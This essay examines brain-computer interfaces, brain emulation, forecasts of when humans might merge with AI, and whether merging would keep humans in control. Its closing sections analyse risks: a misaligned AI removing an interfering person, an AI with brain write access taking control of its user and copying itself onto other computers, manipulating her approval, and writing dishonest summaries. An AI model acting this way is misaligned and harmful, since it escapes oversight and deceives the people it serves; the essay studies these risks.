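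Merge wants to read the brain with ultrasound. Its co-founders say in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that today's electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres. One of them, the scientist Sumner Norman, says ultrasound can still pick out details about 100 micrometres across. A cube of human cortex that size contains roughly 16 neurons, based on the density in the one cubic millimetre that scientists have mapped in detail, so ultrasound alone couldn't show which of them had fired. Merge also plans to add proteins that would make each neuron's activity much easier to detect with ultrasound.

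Merge still needs ultrasound hardware that is small and powerful enough, and it hasn't said how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory assumes that a gene therapy would carry the instructions for making them, but no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and the amount needed for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Merge's first device might still have to sit under the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years. The plan deserves to be taken seriously as research because the founders include scientists who pioneered the underlying techniques, but it isn't yet evidence that healthy people will soon have a BCI.

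Subsense is at least as ambitious and has far less money. It has raised $27 million to develop nanoparticles that a person would inhale like an allergy spray. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that people will merge with machines, joined the company as an adviser in September. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Subsense showed a non-working mock-up of the cap at the announcement. The company is still testing separate parts of the technology, including in mice.

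### A thousand electrodes and 86 billion neurons

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons, and Harrell's has 256.

The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has grown exponentially, though slowly by the standards of computing. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies from five decades and found that this number had doubled every 7.4 years. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. In *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, Musacchio (2026) finds that they were largely right, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons.

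Newer estimates are faster. Using only recordings made after 1990, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calculated a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that light up when they fire. Going from 1,000 neurons to 86 billion takes

$$\log_2\frac{86{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 26.4$$

doublings, which is about 137 years with electrodes. Imaging has already reached a million neurons in mice, so it would need 16.4 more doublings, or about 26 years.

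The imaging figure is less promising than it looks because the technique usually requires genetically altered neurons and a window into the skull, and light doesn't travel far through brain tissue. When imaging a million neurons, a microscope takes only about 20 pictures a second, too few to catch every spike. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) warned that recording more neurons means sacrificing speed, depth or a clear signal, and that scientists were still orders of magnitude from recording a sizable fraction of a mammal's brain.

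Merging might require far fewer than 86 billion channels, though. Harrell can express any sentence he likes through 256 electrodes, partly because neurons involved in movement tend to act together. In a walking experiment that Musacchio describes, three underlying patterns accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in how a population of spinal neurons fired. A small sample of neurons can reveal patterns that simple.

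Thinking may not work the same way. *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes* describes growing evidence that memories and decisions depend on neurons in many regions working together. If so, a device for sharing thoughts would have to cover much more of the brain, even if it recorded only a small fraction of the cells in each region. Adding thousands of channels to the motor cortex would improve cursor control and speech but wouldn't bring such a device much closer.

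### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation avoids the problem of connecting a machine to a living brain. Scientists would need to scan a brain, map its connections and run a model of it. Because the detailed scan requires a dead brain, they would also need recordings of living brains to check the model.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that an emulation, unlike a simulation, must produce the right behaviour for the same internal reasons as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style very well. But if you asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would either have the memory or not.

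To map a brain, scientists preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them, usually with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Scientists finished the first map of a worm's nervous system in 1986, and have since mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons.

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. A global team took seven years to make it, according to the Allen Institute, and it contains half a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Researchers have also mapped a similar piece of human cortex, which is less than a millionth of the brain, but people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

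In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the fly map to build a working computer model with the fly's exact wiring, as Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer*. When the researchers fed it simulated signals from sugar, activity spread through the network and set off the neurons for feeding, in reasonable agreement with recordings from real flies. The model also reproduced a grooming response. However, the researchers kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model can't fly, court or learn.

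A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of what those connections do. Electron microscope images reveal little about which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors detect them, or which channels in its membrane control when it fires. Hormones and other chemicals can also change how whole circuits behave, and learning alters the connections. Nobody knows how much of this a brain emulation must include.

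Forty years ago, scientists mapped the wiring of the worm C. elegans, which has only about 300 neurons. Yet the best recordings capture activity in about half of them, for a few minutes, in worms that can't move. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, says there is still no validated working model of any brain, including the simplest.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, on 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed. But the researchers lacked the data to make it behave like a human brain. They had to guess the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

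Mapping has become much cheaper. The worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse map would take up to 17 years, with $7 billion to $21 billion for checking by people alone. Since then Google has released software that cuts this checking about 80-fold. Other groups can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, or label neurons with different colours to make them easier to trace. Schons now sees a route to a mouse map in about five years. His other estimates, which he published in 2026, are rougher:

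| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| First complete wiring map | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | About $100 billion at today's prices |
| First convincing emulation | About $1 billion, in the 2030s | Tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s |
| How far off this could easily be | Ten times the cost and ten more years | Ten times the cost and 20 to 50 more years |

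In the human column, Schons expects the whole emulation to cost less than the wiring map alone would cost today, so he must be counting on mapping to get much cheaper still. All the emulation dates depend on scientists first succeeding with a fly or a young fish, which he expects within three to eight years. Based on his error bars, a human emulation could arrive as late as the 2090s.

Schons expects scientists to build the first human emulation by combining data from many brains, so it would not have any particular person's memories or personality. Uploading a specific person would be harder and would come later, and he gives no date for that.

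### From restoring to adding

Norman says that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", and that devices which restore lost functions will eventually create new ones. Neuralink seems to agree, since the investment researchers at Contrary Research report that it plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown that the device is consistently safe. Enhancement is plausible for getting information out of the brain. Better decoders and more electrodes could let people move a cursor faster than they can with any mouse, and a healthy person might one day write silently at the speed of speech.

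Thinking with an AI would take more than a faster version of today's implants. Arbaugh's implant sends out cursor movements, and he reads a chatbot's answers on a screen like everyone else, although Vance writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". Harrell's system comes a little closer because a language model helps to choose his words, but the model only predicts what he has already decided to say. If Neuralink's work on imagined speech succeeds, users won't need to move any muscles, but they will still have to compose the words.

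An implant that added to someone's thinking would have to pick up ideas before they became words or movements, and send back something richer than a sensation of touch or a patch of light. No company has published evidence of a device that does both. Such an implant would also have to be far safer than today's. A paralysed person may reasonably risk infection and bleeding from brain surgery to speak again, but a healthy person would be taking those risks for a device that, on present evidence, is at best about as good as a computer mouse.

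## How soon after general intelligence could merging follow?

The dates people give for merging range from a few years to most of a century after AGI. They vary partly because forecasters disagree about how much AI can speed up brain research, and partly because some use "merging" to mean an implant and others a copied brain.

### Kurzweil's schedule

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing in text so well that nobody could tell it from a person. He told the radio programme Science Friday in 2024 that he had also expected AGI by 2029, and described AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have extended their minds millions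 of times over. The first such connection would end the merging lag, so his schedule implies a lag of one to ten years.

His argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Information technology gets exponentially cheaper, he says, because each advance makes the next one easier to design. When he wrote the book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, doubling every sixteen months. This reasoning has worked well for predicting progress in machine intelligence, and 2029 no longer looks early for AGI.

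Extrapolating from past trends works less well for merging. If computing keeps doubling every sixteen months, a dollar will buy about 4,000 times as much of it in 2045 as in 2029. The number of neurons that scientists can record with electrodes has doubled only about every 5.2 years, so it would grow about eightfold over the same period. Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to connect brains to computers instead, but nobody has used such devices in people, so there is no trend to extend. His prediction of merging in the 2030s therefore depends on a person or an AI inventing a much better way to connect to the brain. He also predicted in 2024 that simple brain-computer interfaces would affect daily life within a decade much as smartphones do now, but more than two years later only a few dozen people use one.

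### Amodei's compressed century

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a reason to expect such inventions. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicted that this AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into five to ten years.

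Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or optogenetics, which lets scientists make a neuron fire by shining light on it. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often if far more talent were available.

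He doubts that they could come a hundred times as often, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, while very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The two views are consistent if every project has a minimum duration. AI could run a huge number of projects side by side, but couldn't finish any of them before its slowest experiment ended.

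Amodei expects tools that can read and change the activity of many individual neurons, and he thinks people will probably be able to improve their mental abilities across the board. He doesn't give a date for merging through an implant. He thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably more than five to ten years away even with powerful AI.

His tenfold figure is a guess, as he says, and it applies more to discoveries than to finished products. Chan and colleagues think AI could bring some technologies forward by years or decades. But they also think that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because people would still need specialised materials, regulatory approval and time for experiments.

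### What forecasters expect

Forecasters in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA grant market approval for a brain-computer interface (BCI)* (2025) gave a 6 percent chance that the FDA would explicitly approve an implanted BCI for able-bodied people by the end of 2030. Metaculus' *When will the US FDA grant Neuralink permission to sell and implant* (2020) covers a similar event without a deadline, the approval of a Neuralink device for general consumers. In September 2025, the median forecast was October 2034. Two months later it was June 2034, with a range from August 2029 to January 2043.

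Metaculus's median date for FDA approval of a consumer brain implant, June 2034, is about three and a half years after its median for the first general AI. That gap doesn't predict how soon merging would follow, because the FDA could approve an implant that only replaces a computer mouse. On another Metaculus question, the median date for Elon Musk to have any device implanted in his brain was March 2037, so users apparently don't expect Neuralink's founder to be among the first healthy people to get its implant. Five people also forecast when brain-computer interfaces would be as common as smartphones. Their median was 2066, but the sample is too small to be very informative.

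Forecasts for whole brain emulation are decades later. The median for Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a range of 2042 to 2207. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports a median of 2064 from Anders Sandberg, who has long studied the subject. Neuroscientists gave later dates when Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of a human emulation by 2075, 50 percent by 2125 and 90 percent by 2200. Only about one in thirteen of the people contacted replied, and respondents had to choose from a short list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125.

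None of those dates is conditional on AGI arriving first. On Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked about that case in *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, and 76 forecasters put the chance at 1 percent. On a companion question, they gave a 65 percent chance that radical life-extension treatments would be widely available by then. They seem to expect AGI to transform medicine quickly, but to think copying a mind is too hard to do within five years.

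One could apply Amodei's rule to the survey. If AGI arrives in 2030 and the neuroscientists' median of 2125 describes ordinary progress, 95 years of work would remain, which a tenfold speed-up would cut to nine and a half years. Schons's estimate of the late 2040s would leave less than two years. But some of these forecasters may already have assumed help from AI, in which case dividing by ten counts it twice. They may also all have missed some obstacles. Alstott (2014) warned in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts of emulation consider only some of the technologies it needs, and that slow progress on any of the others could delay it.

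### Which parts of the work can AI shorten?

AI could do much of the work on a new implant faster than people can. Most of this work is thinking or computing, such as designing the electronics, writing the decoder, suggesting materials that irritate the brain less and looking for patterns in existing recordings.

Some steps toward merging would take time even after general intelligence arrives. Testing whether an electrode still works after five years in a sheep takes five years. Patients need time to heal after surgery. Factories have to produce sterile devices, and hospitals need surgeons or robots to implant them. Users also have to learn to use the devices. Learning to move a cursor can take days, but people who receive a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve, often need months before speech sounds clear. A device that sent ideas into the brain would probably take longer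 to learn, since the brain has never received anything like its signals.

Earlier implants show how long all this has taken:

| Device | Starting point | US approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | First patients in 1961 | 1984 | 23 |
| Deep brain stimulation for tremor | First patients in 1987 | 1997 | 10 |
| NeuroPace's epilepsy implant | Pivotal trial began in 2005 | 2013 | 8 |

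The NeuroPace device is the closest comparison, because it reads brain activity and stimulates the brain in response. Its eight years don't include the earlier research or the first tests in people. Approval for one use also doesn't cover others. US regulators approved deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease in 2002, five years after approving it for tremor. Oreskovic reports that companies such as Subsense plan to sell to patients first and consumers later, so they may face a similar wait for a second approval.

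The newer BCIs are still in development. Neuralink, founded in 2016, took eight years to reach its first human implant, and it got permission for a pivotal trial only in November 2026. Researchers started implanting the BrainGate system in paralysed people in 2004, according to *Brains and machines*, and it remains a research device.

Companies spend most of these years collecting evidence. The FDA's official target for reviewing a complete application for a high-risk device is 180 days, though reviews often take longer.

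Amodei thinks trials could go much faster when a treatment works well. He argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely help, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. COVID-19 vaccines worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months. An implant that let people think with an AI might also have an obvious benefit, and a few dozen users could demonstrate it within weeks.

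Proving that it is safe would take longer. If none of *n* people in a trial suffers a certain complication, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 volunteers, that limit is 1 percent. A company could recruit 3,000 people and lower the limit to 0.1 percent in the same time. Extra volunteers can reveal rare complications sooner, but following them for one year would not reveal scarring that takes five years to develop.

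### A worked illustration

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a two-way implant needs ten more years of research at today's pace and then four years of trials. If AI makes the research *s* times as fast but can't shorten the trials, the merging lag in years is

$$\frac{10}{s} + 4$$

A tenfold speed-up in research gives a lag of five years. A hundredfold speed-up still gives just over four, because the research then takes almost no time but the other four years remain. Four years is also quick compared with the devices above. The table shows how the lag changes under other assumptions.

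| Assumption | Lag if research is 10 times as fast | Lag if research is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of research, then four years of trials | 5.0 years | 4.1 years |
| People do eight years of the research before AGI | 4.2 years | 4.0 years |
| Earlier implants or simulations replace two years of trials | 3.0 years | 2.1 years |
| People accept the device after one year of trials | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
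| The device fails at the end of its trials, and fixing it takes one more year of research at today's pace | 9.1 years | 8.1 years |

Eight years of human research before AGI would shorten the lag between AGI and merging by less than ten months, since AI would have done the same work in that time. But each year of trials completed before AGI could shorten the lag by a whole year. The safety records that companies are collecting now may therefore shorten it more than their current designs do, if the eventual device resembles today's. Ten years of data on electrode threads would be little help in establishing the safety of a device that uses ultrasound and gene therapy.

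Simulation could replace some of the trials. Engineers can already model how an implant strains the tissue around it, and Amodei hopes that AI will produce better cell, animal and computer models, so that fewer designs fail in people. But to show how a device would affect someone's memory or judgement, a simulation would have to reproduce much of that person's brain. By the time anyone could build such a simulation, whole brain emulation would be close, and the implant might no longer be the best way to merge.

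People might also decide not to wait. Amodei suggests that new jurisdictions could offer trials with less bureaucracy, and healthy volunteers could travel there. *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* reports that Musk wants an implant that any consumer can get in a routine 30-minute procedure. It also reports that Krishna Shenoy, a neuroscientist and paid consultant to Neuralink, supported implants for paralysed people but opposed elective ones, partly because he worried that only some people would be able to afford them. A country that opposed elective implants could make the lag between general intelligence and merging much longer for its citizens, even if AI had already invented the technology.

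A failed trial costs far more time than slow research does. A company could protect itself by testing several designs at once. If each had a one-in-three chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.87$$

Real designs aren't independent, since all five might fail if scientists have misunderstood how the brain responds to long-term stimulation. AI could reduce that risk by improving the science before the trials begin.

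### Almost at once, or not for decades?

Merging through an implant almost immediately after superintelligence arrives, as some people expect, would require both very fast research and almost no testing in people. To learn how the tissue around an implant will look after five years, even a superintelligence would have to wait or have an extremely good model of the tissue. A headset would avoid surgery and could reach healthy people much sooner, but even a superintelligence couldn't recover details of brain activity that never reach a sensor outside the skull.

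The claim suits whole brain emulation better, although emulation has much further to go. Scanning a preserved brain involves no recovery or follow-up, and engineers could correct a faulty emulation and run it again within minutes. Nearly all the work is imaging, computing and analysis, which AI could spread across many machines. Once the scanners existed and the science was ready, progress might be very fast, but missing data could still slow it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked whether a preserved brain and recordings from other members of the species would provide enough information to create an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median answer was a 40 percent chance, which rose to 62 percent if scientists had also recorded that animal's own brain cells. If those recordings turn out to be necessary, people who want to be emulated would have to let scientists record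 their brains while they are alive.

The opposite claim, that biology would delay merging for decades, is most convincing for gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced one percent of a brain at a time and waited three months after each step to check that the patient was still well, the hundred steps would take 25 years. A smarter surgeon wouldn't make the tissue heal faster. Replacing several parts at once would save time but make it harder to tell which one had caused a problem.

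A two-way implant would take decades only if several trials in a row failed, there was a long ban, or researchers found that the brain can't use such signals. Any of these could happen, but the devices in the table suggest a shorter wait if the science works. If research were ten times faster and trials took four to eight years, the lag in the illustration would be five to nine years. One failure late in the trials would extend it to nine to seventeen years. Volunteers who accepted a barely tested device could cut it to a year or two, but they would be taking the risk before anyone knew whether it was safe.

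## What would the human part contribute to a merged system?

By the time an implant could join a person's thinking to a machine's, the machine would probably be better than the person at almost every kind of thinking. Advocates of merging argue that it would still let people keep up with AI and keep control of it. These are separate claims, because a person could keep up with AI without controlling it, or control it without keeping up, as an official can stop a car race without being able to drive.

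### What the advocates say

In his 2017 essay "The Merge", Sam Altman argued that superhuman AI was coming unless humanity destroyed itself first. If people and AI were two species that both wanted to dominate, they would come into conflict, so he thought it best to put them on the same team. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Altman as saying that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or "figure out what a successful merge looks like".

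Altman used "merge" loosely. Electrodes in the brain would count, but so would becoming close friends with a chatbot, which takes no new technology. His later statements are milder. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects the merge to happen slowly and at least some people to "plug in", and in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people".

Elon Musk's argument is mostly about how fast people can communicate with AI. In an interview described in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and he offered "symbiosis" with AI as a way to avoid the same fate. According to Fortune (2024), he said that AI would get bored waiting for people who communicate at a few bits per second, and that it would be "like talking to a tree". He guessed in a podcast interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript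 for Elon Musk*) that implants might carry a megabit per second within five years. In September 2026 he extended the argument to safety, saying that human bandwidth peaks at about 100 bits per second and that any technology that raises it would improve the alignment between people and machines, according to a Chinese news report, 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026).

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expresses the hope that merging with machines will let humans keep collective control of the world, and says it is hard to imagine how they will do so otherwise.

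### Are the fingers really too slow?

Musk's argument assumes that the brain has much more to send than the fingers and mouth can carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tested something close to this by working out how much information people handle in many different tasks. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so with five characters to a word she produces

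$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Her fingers could be limiting her speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, covers his eyes and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and one champion memorised his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the limit, the turning should take much longer. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits per second.

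Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having far more to say than you can express "the Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so she feels as though she has them all at once, but she has them one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around the limit.

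The main scientific objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, estimates that posture alone requires about 465 bits per second. His company, Paradromics, which makes implants, also argues that simple laboratory decisions understate what the brain is processing, because someone who sorts pictures into cats and dogs sees a whole scene but reports only one bit per picture.

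These are good objections to 10 bits per second as a description of the brain. They give much less support to Musk's case, because he wants to send thoughts to a computer rather than the signals that control his balance. Sauerbrei himself told the New York Times that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024), and Angle agrees that the estimate counts against the idea that slow input and output are what hold people back.

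The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table lists speech at 39 bits per second and reading at 28 to 45, partly because researchers differ in how much they subtract for the predictability of language. But even at 50 bits per second, a person would use only 1/20,000 of a one-megabit-per-second link.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, though nobody has measured one. Jiang still expects diminishing returns, because an implant that reads more of the brain also picks up more that the user doesn't mean to send. A word may be active in her language system because she is about to say it, has just read it, or has decided not to say it. She has to choose what to send, which takes time. Better decoders could cut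 errors and guess the ends of her sentences, which might make her several times faster than she is at a keyboard. But to reach Musk's megabit per second, she would have to form messages about a hundred thousand times as fast as a typist does.

Information can probably flow faster from the machine to the person than the other way. According to *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for work with AI agents, people can tell an agent at most about 20 bits per second, roughly the rate of speech, but an agent can convey much more because it can answer with a diagram instead of a paragraph. Faster answers don't help someone who is slow to work out what she wants. They also wouldn't amount to uploading skills. As Jiang explains, a pianist's brain activity fits her own hands and years of corrected mistakes, so a copy in someone else's cortex wouldn't fit his. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could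 write facts into the brain.

### Do people still improve the machine?

A human can improve a merged system even if she is slower than the machine, as long as her judgement is good enough. Studies of human-AI teams provide some evidence on this if they compare the team with the AI alone as well as with the person alone. Many studies, including METR's trials of programmers, leave out the comparison with the AI alone, so they show whether AI helps people but not whether the team does better than the AI would by itself.

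*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone. On average, the teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners. The teams did about half a standard deviation better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by about as much when the AI was better.

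Two of the experiments show the pattern. In one, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In the other, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73 percent of the time and people only 55 percent, and together they got 69 percent. The people who were good at identifying birds were apparently also good at judging when to overrule the AI, while the people who were bad at spotting fake reviews were not.

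The systems in those experiments are now very old, and most of the tasks were decisions with a fixed set of answers. Teams did relatively better when they had to create something. But Bean, Payne and colleagues found the same weakness with chatbots in a larger 2025 trial, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people without them. The chatbot users often left out important details and didn't always accept a correct suggestion. A better interface might fix some of this, which is a small point in favour of merging.

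People clearly add something in work where AI is still unreliable, such as difficult debugging. But their contribution shrinks as AI improves, and AGI is by definition as good as the top experts.

In chess, human judgment added less to a computer's play as the programs improved. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted matches in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind against teams that included grandmasters, because they were good at deciding which program to trust. For some years people cited this as proof that a human with a machine would beat a machine alone. Then the programs got much stronger, and a person who overruled one was more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. Top correspondence players are still allowed to use programs for days over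 a single move, and nearly all their games now end in draws.

The person also slows the machine down. Suppose that a machine works 50 times as fast as a person and does 95 percent of a project, measured by how long a person would take over it, while the person does the other 5 percent. The pair's speed, compared with a person working alone, is

$$\frac{1}{0.05 + 0.95/50} \approx 14$$

The machine alone would go 50 times as fast, so it could finish three projects while the pair finished one. An implant that made the person twice as fast would raise the pair's speed to about 23 times. Speeding up the machine instead would help less, because without the implant the human share of the work limits the pair to 20 times. The human share sets a limit in AI research too.

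| Share of the work left to the person | Pair's speed with a machine 50 times as fast | Pair's speed with a machine 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 34 times | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 48 times | 500 times |
| None | 50 times | 1,000 times |

A merged person could therefore keep up only if the machine did almost all of the work. Her contribution might still be valuable if she decided what the work was for.

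### Who would be in charge?

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis thinks even this role would be an illusion. He argues that if the artificial part of a merged mind had vastly more capacity than the brain, the biological part would be insignificant, and the result would be a machine with a little human tissue attached.

The share of a merged system's capacity that the human supplies is a poor measure of the human's control over it. A ship's captain supplies none of the power that moves the ship, but she is in charge because the crew and the engines do what she orders. Whether the human would be in charge of a merged system likewise depends on whether the AI would do what the human orders.

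niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, looked for an explanation of how BCIs would lead to safe AI and couldn't find a clear one, although Musk had founded a whole company on the idea. Most proposals for merging turned out to be proposals for faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and correct it. An implant would let her do these things more quickly, but if none of them makes the AI safe, doing them faster won't help much.

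niplav also argues that an implant gives a fixed advantage while AI keeps improving. Suppose it makes a supervisor twice as effective, and the AI she supervises doubles in ability every year. The implant has then bought her one year. An implant that made her ten times as effective would buy a little over three.

The most serious objection is that an AI whose goals differ from hers would have a reason to get rid of anyone who could interfere with its plans, and a person wired into its decisions could interfere a great deal. Merging would therefore help only if the AI were already aligned with her or didn't single-mindedly pursue a goal. niplav assumes that it does, which is a strong assumption about real systems. But anyone who drops that assumption still has to explain what would make the AI defer to her.

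Part of the confusion comes from treating every use of a brain-computer interface (BCI) as a merge. Drawing on another forum writer, niplav divides these uses into enhancement, merging and "alignment aid". Enhancement would make people cleverer, including those who build dangerous AI. Alignment aid means using recordings of brain activity to teach an AI what people value. It needs only a device that reads from the brain, and a few volunteers could provide the data for everyone, so it could succeed even if nobody merged.

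The best defense of merging is that a person would supply the goals. Strad, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI anchored in someone's thoughts and desires would be more firmly tied to that person's interests than one programmed to serve them. Neither speed nor bandwidth rules this out. An order to stop takes one bit, and in the table above, a person who does a thousandth of the work barely slows a machine that is 50 times as fast.

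The reply explains why people might still matter after AI has overtaken them, but it leaves very little use for an implant, because a person can send one bit with a keyboard. An implant would be worthwhile only if it could pick up goals that the person can't put into words, or let them follow the AI's reasoning well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

niplav considers versions of both. An AI could show her possible outcomes and read from her brain how much she likes each one. The trouble is that the brain may not store what she ultimately wants separately from her habits and her views about how to get it. Someone who craves a cigarette while trying to give up would send a very clear signal, and it would be the wrong one. She might also watch an AI's thoughts as it had them and veto the bad ones. Here her slowness matters again. At an ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, she needs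 about four minutes for a thousand-word summary of a plan, and in that time a machine 50 times as fast as a person does three and a half hours of human work. She can keep up if she reads only summaries, but then her control depends on whether the AI writes honest ones.

Specialists have had similar doubts. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a workshop where 16 researchers spent two hours ranking ways that neurotechnology might help to align AI. They thought the most helpful approaches were generally the hardest and slowest to build, and might not be ready before AGI. But they expected the approach closest to merging, which interleaves human and AI thinking, to be hard to build without being especially helpful. Two hours of brainstorming is weak evidence, but the researchers' doubts carry some weight because they had come looking for reasons to be hopeful.

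niplav ended up somewhat more favourable to BCI research than before, valuing it perhaps 1.5 times as highly, while still expecting more from other work such as learning to interpret what happens inside AI systems.

### An open line into the brain

Thinking with an AI requires an implant that can write to the brain, but that ability would also make the implant dangerous. People have had a lot of practice resisting other people's words, but as niplav points out, nothing has prepared the brain to resist an opponent that acts directly on its neurons. An AI with write access might take control of a person and use her to copy itself onto other computers. A read-only device would prevent this particular attack, but it couldn't send the AI's part of the shared thinking to the brain.

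A subtler kind of manipulation would undermine the idea that the human supplies the system's goals. If an AI's task is to win her approval, changing what she approves of may be easier than doing what she wants. She would then feel entirely satisfied, but her satisfaction would not show that the AI was serving her.

Other people could abuse an implant too. Jiang explains that a sensitive enough device might detect an emotion or preference that its user hasn't chosen to reveal. Employers might want to know which staff are bored, and a dictatorship would want to know who is only pretending to be loyal. niplav mentions an analysis of how BCIs might support a lasting global tyranny. Coercion needn't involve a government. If merged workers got more done, people who refused the surgery could lose their jobs to those who had accepted it.

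Someone with an implant also depends on whoever maintains it. Zheng and Meister recall that the main companies behind an earlier generation of retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Torres expects the computers that digital minds run on to be owned by a few billionaires who have no wish to share them. An emulated person would be in the weakest position, because the machine's owner could pause, copy or edit her.

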